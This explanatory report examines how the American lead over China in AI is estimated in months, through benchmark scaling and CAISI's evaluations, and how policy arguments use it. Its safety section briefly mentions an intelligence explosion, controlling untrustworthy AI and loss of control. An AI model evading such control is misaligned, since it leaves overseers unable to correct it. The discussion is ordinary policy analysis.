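# The American lead over China in AI: how it is estimated in months and how far the estimates can be trusted

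## What does it mean to be months ahead in AI?

The American lead over China in AI is the time between American developers reaching a level of AI capability and Chinese developers reaching the same level. Officials, companies and analysts usually put it at six to eighteen months, though most measurements from 2026 fall at the low end of that range or below it. The lead cannot be observed directly. Estimating it requires choosing which models to compare and how to score them, and reasonable people make different choices.

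### The models and how developers make them

The lead concerns large general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and computer code and increasingly carry out long tasks by themselves. The most capable models at a given date make up the frontier. In the United States, the main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with Meta and SpaceXAI. In China, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), they include Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and DeepSeek, whose R1 model upset stock markets in January 2025.

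Developers train an AI model by feeding a neural network enormous amounts of text and other data while software adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. More compute generally makes a model more capable, but the amount needed to reach a given level of capability changes over time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public records of AI models and their training, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and DeepSeek's R1 about 4 × 10²⁴, roughly a fifth as many. R1 is still much stronger on Epoch's scale, because developers found better methods in the 22 months between the two models.

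Computation on this scale needs thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. American export controls restrict the sale of such chips, and of the machines that make them, to China. Chinese companies have got round the rules in part through smuggling, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported in July 2026.

A developer can keep a trained model's weights private and sell access over the internet, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their best models. Or it can release an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. Most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. A laboratory that is behind can also learn from a stronger model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs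 of another. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of distilling American models through millions of exchanges.

Testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known example, a model must fix several hundred real problems in public software projects. Developers can train on a public benchmark, by accident or on purpose, so some testers also keep held-out benchmarks that nobody outside has seen. The US government's tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its web page now uses the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it published its evaluations of Chinese models under the older name.

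### Looking back and looking forward

A lead in months is the time between the date American models reached a level of capability and the date Chinese models matched it. A difference in scores on a single day does not measure that time directly. In October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models at around 3 percent. Converting that figure to months requires knowing how long American models took to gain the last 3 percent, which might be a few weeks on a test where scores are rising fast, or a year on one where every good model is already close to full marks.

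There are also two ways to count the months, which the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 distinguishes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has today. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability.

The backward-looking and forward-looking lags can differ widely. Suppose the best American model scores 100, the best Chinese model scores 88, and American models have been gaining 2 points a month. The best American model scored 88 six months ago, so the backward-looking lag is six months, regardless of how fast Chinese models are improving. The forward-looking lag depends on how quickly Chinese models gain the remaining 12 points.

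| Chinese gain per month | Backward-looking lag today | Forward-looking lag today | Backward-looking lag in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 6 months | 8 months | 9 months |
| 2 points | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 points | 6 months | 4 months | none |

If the gap is *D* points and progress is steady, with the leader gaining *g* points a month and the follower gaining *h*, then the backward-looking lag is *D/g* months and the forward-looking lag is *D/h* months. The two are equal only if *g* = *h*.

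Put another way, today's forward-looking lag is the backward-looking lag that a tester will measure on the day the follower arrives. In the first row of the table, Chinese models reach 100 after eight months, and on that day American models will have passed 100 eight months earlier. The two lags therefore agree only if the lag is the same on arrival as it is now. (Strictly, progress need not be steady for this. A follower that repeated every American spurt and stall at a fixed delay would do as well, but that is a good deal to assume.)

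Most published figures are backward-looking, because a forward-looking figure requires a forecast of each side's chips, talent and methods. Someone who hears that China is six months behind and concludes that it will match today's best American model in six months is assuming, probably without noticing, that both countries are moving at the same speed.

For July 2026, scaling01 estimated both lags from one set of scores. Moonshot's new Kimi K3 scored between two American models released 4.4 and 5.3 months before it, so the backward-looking lag was between those two figures. For the forward-looking lag, a trend line through the best Chinese models reached the level of Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, in March 2027, 11 months after that model's launch. Unequal speed explains only part of the difference between the two lags. The 11 months are counted from Mythos Preview's launch in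 April, and three of them had passed when Kimi K3 appeared. Counted from Kimi K3's release, the same forecast gives a lag of a little under eight months.

The estimate is a range, 4.4 to 5.3 months, because capability rises in steps. Laboratories release models weeks or months apart, and a Chinese model seldom exactly matches the score of an American one. The analyst has to measure the lag from the American model that scored just above it, which gives a shorter lag, or the one just below, which gives a longer lag, or else draw a smooth line through all the models.

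### What an estimate has to settle first

Models improve faster at some tasks than at others, so any estimate of a lead in months has to compare a particular capability or mix of capabilities. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, was similar in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of about six months. At cyber tasks, such as building an attack on a known software flaw, it was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a gap of about four months.

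Estimates of the lead also depend on which models count. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, defines the frontier as the highest-scoring model publicly or commercially available on a given date. This public frontier is what outsiders can usually test, but laboratories have their newest models before anyone else does. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, or some version of it, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. An estimate that counts internal models would make the American date six weeks earlier, but it would also have to use internal dates for Chinese models, and those are mostly unknown.

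The gap between open-weight and closed models is another measure, which writers sometimes treat as the gap between the two countries. NDTV, in an article on Kimi K3 and other Chinese models, quoted a technology executive who said that the open-source gap had shrunk from ten months to four. Epoch AI also finds an average gap of four months between the best open-weight and closed models since January 2026. But some American models are open and some Chinese ones are closed. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and a month later Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only as a paid service. The two comparisons give similar results when the best open model is Chinese, as it has been for much of 2026, and the best Chinese model is open.

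The estimated lead also depends on which date is used for each model. Epoch's records for OpenAI's o3 list both 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and 16 April 2025, when customers could use it. A Chinese model that matched o3 on 20 July 2025 would have been seven months behind counting from the first date and three counting from the second. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted its weights eleven days later, so the choice of date hardly matters for that model.

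One could instead count from the day training finished. This would change the estimate only if laboratories in one country held back their finished models longer than those in the other. If American laboratories spend three months on testing before release and Chinese ones spend one, a six-month lag between releases means an eight-month lag between finished models. In scaling01's view, American laboratories test more thoroughly for safety, which could add about a month to the true lead. That is a guess, but the direction seems right.

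Finally, an estimate can compare the two countries' best laboratories or their whole industries. Epoch compares the best model from each country. This suits readers who want to know when a capability first exists in China, but it is little help in judging how many companies could supply it. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens in China. On that view, a setback at DeepSeek or Moonshot matters less than it would if China had only one serious contender.

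The choice also affects forecasts. When scaling01 extended the trend of Moonshot's own models instead of that of the whole Chinese frontier, the forward-looking lag to Mythos Preview dropped from 11 months to 8.6. But scaling01 concedes that Moonshot is one of the two fastest-improving Chinese laboratories, and that picking the fastest after the fact partly selects for luck.

### Where "six to eighteen months" comes from

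The range of six to eighteen months spans figures that different people published at different times for different models, and no single study found it. The lower half is better documented. Axios reported in July 2026 that American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of six to twelve months. Two of the best-known measurements fall within those estimates. CAISI (2026) measured a lead of eight months over DeepSeek's V4 model, and Epoch found an average lead of seven months since 2023.

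The upper half of the range mostly describes the past. Epoch's largest gap since 2023 is 14 months. SIA.RU's *Китай вплотную подобрался к США в гонке ИИ* (2026), an item from a Russian regional news agency, gives a year and a half as the gap before it shrank to a few months, which is weak evidence for an eighteen-month gap today. Accounts of how far behind China started vary even more than accounts of where it is now. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) says China went from as much as five years behind to just a few months.

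Estimates since July have mostly been lower than the range of six to eighteen months suggests. In August, Representative Ro Khanna wrote in a letter to the Commerce Department of Chinese models "potentially only 3-6 months behind" (Khanna, 2026). In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described them as slipping to as much as nine months behind. The midpoint of the range, twelve months, is longer than any of these estimates for 2026, so it would be a mistake to treat the range as an error bar with the truth probably near the middle.

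Analysts estimate the lead in three ways. One is to run American and Chinese models on the same benchmarks and find when an American model first did as well as the Chinese one does now. CAISI and Epoch use this method. Another is to estimate how much computing power each country has, and then how long developers with the smaller supply would need to train a model like the leader's.

The third method is expert judgment. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, estimated the lead at about six months at a Harvard forum in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Western experts generally give similar estimates, according to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, New York Times, 2026). Experts have usually seen the published test results, so an estimate that matches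 a tester's may not be independent evidence.

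## What do governments and companies argue from an American lead?

People who agree on the length of the American lead disagree about what to do with it. Sullivan, with his estimate of six months, warned his Harvard audience that each country might neglect safety in its effort to beat the other, as The Harvard Crimson reported. Others start from about the same figure and conclude that American developers must not slow down, or that Washington should cut China off from advanced chips, or that it should use the lead to bargain. These arguments have the same four premises:

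1. The United States is ahead of China by *L* months.
2. Policymakers know *L* well enough to act on it.
3. The lead will last, or grow, under the proposed policy.
4. The United States can turn a lead of that length into something worth having, such as military security, safer AI or an agreement with Beijing.

The conclusion is that the United States should adopt the policy.

Washington has fixated on the size of the gap for years, according to Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, but people who follow it disagree about how well it is known. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, told the Aspen Security Forum on 15 July 2026 that "we actually do have a pretty good handle on the lead" and put it at six to nine months on average.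 Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next day. Within a week, Chow wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks and quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as saying, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." By the end of the month, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations put the lead at six to eight months, close to Chhabra's estimate.

One way to test each argument is to suppose that the estimate of the lead is wrong by six months. That is about as long as most estimates of the lead itself, but an error of that size is not far-fetched after that July.

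### A lead too thin to risk

The day after Kimi K3 came out, David Sacks wrote on X that the model was "scoring at or near the frontier" while America was "tying itself in knots". Sacks is an AI investor who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He was objecting to bans on new data centres and to a push for federal approval of models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. He wants the government to address risks "in a targeted way" and otherwise leave developers alone.

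Sacks did not give the lead in months. His argument depends on how the lead compares with the delay that regulation would cause, and different rules cause different kinds of delay. If a review held back every American model for a month, a five-month lead in released models would shrink to four months and stay there, because the delay does not add up from one model to the next. A ban on data centres could do more harm by slowing progress itself. If both countries had been moving at the same pace and American developers became a tenth slower, they would lose 1.2 months of progress every year, and a five-month lead would be gone in a little over four years.

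In theory, a six-month error in the estimated lead matters a good deal to the case against reviewing models before release. A month's review would still leave the best American releases ten months ahead of the best Chinese ones if the true lead were eleven months, but would put them a month behind if there were no lead.

Sacks's conclusion does not seem to change with the size of the lead. Axios noted that he has championed the same approach for years, and in that time Epoch's estimate of the gap was sometimes much larger than it is now. He also has other reasons for the approach, including a suspicion that some companies want regulation for their own advantage, and those reasons would need an answer whatever the size of the lead.

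### A lead that policy could widen

Anthropic draws nearly the opposite conclusion from a narrow lead. It argues that when Chinese laboratories are close behind, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic therefore wants a longer lead. Five weeks before Kimi K3 appeared, it had also proposed giving the government the power to block models that fail independent safety tests, the sort of rule Sacks objects to.

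Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, describes two scenarios for the competition in 2028. In one, Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and disrupted distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead still growing. In the other, Washington has not acted, and Chinese models are "only a few months behind". China then makes up for its slightly weaker models by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and by selling cheap AI abroad.

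When it wrote, Anthropic estimated that the United States led by "at least several months". Its argument that policy could lengthen this lead rests mostly on computing power. Developers with more of it can run more experiments and so find better methods, and the advantage compounds as AI models take over more of the research. Anthropic argues that the extra months would give democracies time to set rules for AI and let them get dangerous capabilities first. Its example is the model Mythos Preview, which helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone fixed the flaws.

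McGuire, who led policy on China and AI at the National Security Council under President Biden, made a similar argument before the Beijing summit of May 2026. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he put the lead at eight months and thought that much tighter export controls could extend it to eighteen or twenty-four. Chhabra said at Aspen that without distillation the United States could have been "a year to 18 months ahead", which implies that distillation has shortened the lead by three to twelve months.

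This argument depends little on the current length of the lead. A policy that adds ten months looks attractive to anyone who wants a longer lead, whether the United States is two months ahead or fourteen. The estimate of the added months matters more, and it is open to doubt. McGuire gives no calculation for his estimate, and Anthropic's 12 to 24 months belongs to a hypothetical scenario. If the policy's true effect were six months smaller, the bottom of Anthropic's range would be a lead of six months, about the same as the current one.

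It is also hard to see what measurement would count against the controls. Anthropic calls them "incredibly successful" and attributes the closeness of Chinese models to talent, loopholes and distillation, so a long lead becomes evidence that controls work and a short one evidence that they need tightening. Both may be true, but checking would require an estimate of how long the lead would have been without controls, which benchmark scores don't provide. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips and models it wants to restrict, so its estimates deserve the same scrutiny as those of chip sellers who want fewer restrictions.

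### Time to spend on safety

A lead could also give American developers time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do AI research themselves and quickly become far more capable than people. Developers would then face new problems in controlling these systems and might need to pause. *The Free World Must Prevail* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the example of a six-month delay in the middle of the explosion. Developers could also move a large share of their computing power from making models stronger to making them safe. Aschenbrenner calls this "cashing in" part of the lead.

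Aschenbrenner thinks a two-month lead would leave no time for any of this, because fear of China would make American developers keep going without a pause. He considers a lead of about two years healthy.

The lag that matters to a developer that pauses is the forward-looking one, which most published figures do not give. The table shows how much of the lead would remain after a pause. The middle row uses a lag of eight months, close to scaling01's forecast of how long Chinese models would take after Kimi K3 to match Mythos Preview. The rows on either side show the result if the lag is six months shorter or longer.

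| Forward-looking lag | Left after a 2-month pause | Left after a 6-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | none | overtaken four months before the pause ends |
| 8 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 14 months | 12 months | 8 months |

So a six-month error in the estimate determines whether the leader would still be ahead after the pause. The table is probably a little too pessimistic, because it assumes that the follower keeps its speed while the leader pauses. A follower that learns by distilling the leader's models would slow down too. Aschenbrenner's two-year lead would be long enough even with a six-month error, since 18 months would still leave a year after a six-month pause. But no estimate from 2026 comes near two years.

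A leading company would also have to decide when to pause. The summary *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* discusses a plan in which a responsible leading company is willing to slow down for several months. The company would continue until its AI systems were good enough to take over much of the safety work, then pause. Pausing earlier would use up those months before they were most valuable. But methods for controlling untrustworthy AI may fail before the company reaches that point. With a large lead, the company might slow down differently, so the timing of the pause also depends on an estimate of *L*.

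### How the gap affects the leader's caution

Would a leader with more time really be more careful? Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied this with a simple model of a race. A number of teams, *n*, compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
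- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for weaker capability by taking fewer precautions.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works.

The number *e* measures enmity. At 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

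Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by dropping its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s*. The second team therefore gains nothing by undercutting the leader if *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ/*e* without being undercut, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more.

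In this model, doubling the gap doubles the leader's safety, up to the maximum. With full enmity, the winner causes a disaster three times out of four if the gap is 0.25 and half the time if it is 0.5. Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the gap.

The model does not measure the lead in months, but one can convert it by assuming how much time precautions take. If dropping them all would save a developer twelve months, then at full enmity no lead gives a safety level of 0, a six-month lead gives 0.5, and a twelve-month lead gives 1. An estimate of six months that could be wrong by six months either way would then cover the whole range from recklessness to complete safety. If all the precautions take only three months, any lead longer than that is enough for complete safety, whether it is six months or twelve. Reducing the time that precautions take would therefore do some of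 the same good as a longer lead.

The surprising result concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know everyone's capability with teams that know only their own, and with teams that know nobody's, not even their own. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
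| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 42% |

(A higher *μ* means that capability counts for more in the race, and cutting corners for less.)

In every column, safety averaged over all possible gaps is highest when teams do not know where they stand. Cutting corners only slightly raises such a team's chance of winning, whereas a leader that knows a rival is right behind it has to cut them. But the effect of knowing the gap depends on its size, making a leader safer if its lead is long and more reckless if it is short. In the first column, ignorant teams choose a safety level of 0.5, while a fully informed leader chooses Δ, which is higher than 0.5 in one case out of four.

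Taken literally, this means that testers who publish accurate estimates of a short American lead may make the race more dangerous. That is a poor reason to stop testing, because the United States and China already know a good deal about each other's models. Stopping would leave them with partial knowledge, which the last column shows can be worse than full knowledge.

The model also assumes a finishing line and a single winner. Anthropic rejects that picture of the competition between the two countries and expects a continuing contest that nobody conclusively wins. How cautious the leader can be also depends on its lead over its nearest rival, which for a leading American laboratory may well be another American laboratory. Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observes that Silicon Valley's leaders point to China as the reason they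 cannot stop, while the fiercest pressure seems to come from one another. If so, a long national lead does little for safety unless American companies slow down together. That would probably take an agreement among them or a law, and Sacks argues against laws of that kind.

### A lead as bargaining power

In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave another reason to stay ahead. He said Beijing was interested in discussing limits on the use of AI because the United States had the lead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

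McGuire did not think the existing lead was enough. When the two governments held talks on AI safety in 2024, he writes, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He argues that as long as China believes it can catch up, it will not accept limits that might stop it. He would tighten the controls until Beijing saw a wide and rapidly growing gap and began to fear what American AI could do. China would then have reason to accept an agreement that restrained American models even modestly, and to comply with it, since better American AI would help detect cheating. Aschenbrenner has a similar plan but would wait until it was clear that the United States would win. He would then offer China a deal that included a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs.

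*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not agree to limit the pace of AI development if the agreement leaves it permanently in second place, as a simple freeze would. The longer the American lead, the less acceptable a freeze would be to China. Salib proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China's progress, then drop the threat in return for limits that bind both countries.

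The summit between Trump and Xi in Washington in September 2026 was the first test of these ideas. Beforehand, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss limits on the speed of AI development. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), however, thought that neither country was ready to slow down, though they had plenty to discuss (*How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*). Campbell (2026) thought narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks was possible (*The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*).

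The outcome was roughly the narrower one. The two sides agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, and a channel to communicate about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups. Sullivan said in October that he did not think China was ready for an agreement on pace.

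An agreement of this size does not seem to require any particular lead. The two governments reached it in a year when published estimates ran from weeks to nine months, and a six-month error would hardly have changed it. Binding limits of the kind McGuire wants would depend more on the size of the lead. He hopes for 18 to 24 months, and a government that thought it had 18 months but had 12 would overestimate how much it could ask for. Even then, American bargaining power depends on how far behind Beijing believes it is. If Chinese officials see a Chinese model at the top of a public ranking and conclude that they have nearly caught up, a real American lead will win few concessions.

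### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that people who cite the lead to justify speed will ever give up any of it for the sake of caution. They expect a short lead to be used to argue that slowing down would let China catch up, and a long one to argue that slowing down would waste it. Chief executives who tell Washington that they cannot slow down are already making the first argument. Aschenbrenner would answer that the time to use the lead has not come, and that a country without one will have no choice when it does. That is a fair explanation of why the lead has not been used for caution so far, but it is less reassuring about the future. He also thinks that a lead of only months could be decisive during an intelligence explosion, which is when he wants the United States to give some months up. Leaders would then be under the most pressure to keep racing just when his plan requires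 them to stop. A rule adopted in advance, such as Anthropic's proposal to let the government block unsafe models, would help if the government was willing to use it with China close behind.

Racing may also provoke China. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a contest for national survival helps create the dangerous race it assumes. There are signs of this in China. Thorbecke reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Defenders of a longer lead reply that China was competing anyway. Anthropic points out that Beijing's large chip industry programmes began years before the export controls.

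That reply shows that American policy did not start the competition, but the policy may still affect it. In the race model, the leader's safety depends on the gap divided by the follower's enmity, so a policy that doubles both leaves the leader no safer. Aschenbrenner himself thinks China might try to sabotage Western projects if it faced certain defeat, which is one of his reasons for offering it a deal. A very long lead could therefore be more dangerous than a moderate one if the United States gained it before offering the deal.

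Under a different proposal, both countries would accept limits that each could verify, which would make the length of the lead matter less. *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which an American president proposes joint regulation and China agrees. The forecasters think this is plausible because China shares many of the same worries about social disruption and loss of control. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo presented the plan as roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development. A six-month error in the estimated lead would be minor compared with a decade.

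McGuire replies that such an agreement would be impossible to verify and that China would be unlikely to keep it. Aschenbrenner thinks it would be unstable even if both governments meant well at first. He contrasts it with nuclear disarmament in the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons and secretly building a few more would have changed little. If a few months of extra AI progress can give a decisive advantage, the temptation to cheat is much stronger.

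The disagreement is then about how long a cheater would need to pull decisively ahead, and how long the other side would need to notice and respond. If inspectors would find a secret project in three months, the agreement can hold when the project needs two years but probably can't when it needs two months, however far apart the two countries were when they signed.

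## How are test scores turned into a lag in months?

CAISI's first evaluations of Chinese models gave no lag in months. In September 2025 CAISI ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and reported that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In December CAISI (2025) published a similar table for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Kimi scored 40% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5%. On problems based on a Stanford mathematics tournament, Kimi was slightly ahead, 93.1% to 91.8%. There is no obvious way to combine those two results, and neither involves a date.

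Getting from such a table to a lag takes five steps:

1. Choose the benchmarks.
2. Run the models on them under conditions that are as equal as possible.
3. Fit a single scale of ability to all the scores.
4. Plot each model's ability against its release date, and mark each country's frontier, meaning the models that beat everything the country had released before.
5. Measure the horizontal distance between the two frontiers, which is the lag.

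The second step involves considerable judgment. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it ran the model on its own servers, capped how much text each model could read and write on long tasks, and had the American developers' outer safeguards switched off so that refusals would not be mistaken for a lack of ability. It also used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, without which the mathematics scores were 5–10% lower.

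### One scale for many tests

CAISI and Epoch AI both build their scales with item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing. Examiners use it to compare students who took different tests. They treat each student's ability and each question's difficulty as unknown numbers, then find the values that best fit the record of who answered which questions correctly. For AI, models take the place of students and benchmark tasks take the place of questions.

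CAISI uses the simplest version. If model *i* has ability *θᵢ* and task *j* has difficulty *δⱼ*, the probability that the model solves the task is

*pᵢⱼ* = σ(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model solves a task half the time if its ability equals the task's difficulty, nearly always if its ability is far higher, and almost never if it is far lower.

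Under this formula, raising a model's ability by a fixed amount multiplies its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor on every task. CAISI reports ability in points, and 400 points multiply the odds by ten, as in the Elo ratings of chess players. Two hundred points multiply them by about three, and one unit of *θ* is about 174 points. Only differences in points have meaning, because adding 100 points to every model and every task would leave all the predicted probabilities the same.

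IRT can also compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model solves half the tasks on an easy test and a new model solves half the tasks on a hard one. A third model takes both tests and solves 80% of the easy one and 20% of the hard one. Assume that all the tasks within a test are equally difficult. The third model's odds of solving a task are 4 on the easy test and ¼ on the hard one. These differ by a factor of 16, so the hard tasks are about 480 points more difficult. The old model is 240 points below the third and the new model is 240 points above it. The new model is therefore 480 points better than the old one, and the old one should solve about 6% of the hard test.

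Any chart that covers several years needs links of this kind, because the tests that challenge today's models were far too hard for older ones, and the tests used for older models are now too easy. CAISI therefore still includes results from retired benchmarks, such as Cybench, in the calculation.

### Eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI first published a lag in months from this method on 1 May 2026, in the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that gave the well-known figure of eight months. The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of them were held out. One was a non-public part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, and the other was PortBench, CAISI's own test, in which a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. These are the results that CAISI reported for V4 and two American models:

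| Domain | Benchmark | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
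| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| **All domains** | **Ability in points** | **1260 ± 28** | **999 ± 27** | **800 ± 28** |

(V4's cyber score is partly an estimate. CAISI ran it on a sample of the challenges and used IRT to infer how it would have done on the rest.)

In fitting the scale, CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. Otherwise, benchmarks with more tasks would count for more, and SWE-Bench Verified, with 489 tasks, would far outweigh OTIS-AIME, with 30. The choice of equal weights still affects the size of the gap. Abstract reasoning, with one of the nine benchmarks, counts as much as mathematics, with three. V4 almost equals GPT-5.5 in mathematics but is far behind it in abstract reasoning, so giving mathematics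 more weight would have made the gap smaller.

GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4. Since 400 points multiply the odds by ten, 460 points multiply them by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. V4's odds are 1 to 14, so it solves the task about 7% of the time. The same calculation for other tasks gives:

| GPT-5.5 solves the task | Opus 4.6 solves it | V4 solves it |
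|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 96% | 88% |
| 90% | 67% | 39% |
| 50% | 18% | 7% |
| 10% | 2% | 1% |

This seems to contradict the benchmark results, where V4 never does nearly that badly. This is partly because benchmarks mix easy tasks with hard ones. If both models always solve the easy half of a benchmark, and GPT-5.5 solves each task in the hard half 50% of the time, then GPT-5.5 scores 75% and V4 scores 53%. But that can't explain everything. The two models are only 7 percentage points apart on SWE-Bench Verified and 5 on FrontierScience, which is hard to reconcile with a factor of 14 on every task. V4's 800 points are an average that understates its ability at some kinds of work and overstates it at others.

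To turn 800 points into months, CAISI looked for an American model that performed about as well and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The match is again an average across the nine benchmarks. Four of them also appear in CAISI's December 2025 table, and V4 beats GPT-5's scores there on all four, by 11 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified and by three to five on the others. The comparison is rough because CAISI may have changed its test settings in between, but it suggests that V4 matches GPT-5 on average only because it is weaker on some of the remaining benchmarks.

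CAISI also compares the two countries' frontiers as a whole. Its chart uses 16 benchmarks and 35 models, with a straight line fitted to each country's frontier models by least squares. The American line runs roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. According to CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2, the lines start with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model to reason at length before answering. This method doesn't require CAISI to pick the closest American model, but it assumes that progress since o1 has been steady enough for a straight line.

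Even if the models CAISI tested had been unlucky in the tasks they failed, the eight-month lag would have changed by less than a month. The size of the change depends on how fast American models were improving. If GPT-5's score should also be about 800 points, American models gained 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 a month. At a rounded rate of 50 points a month, an error of 28 points in V4's score changes the lag by a little over half a month. If the American model's score is equally uncertain, the combined error is about 40 points (the square root of 28² + 28²), or 0.8 months.

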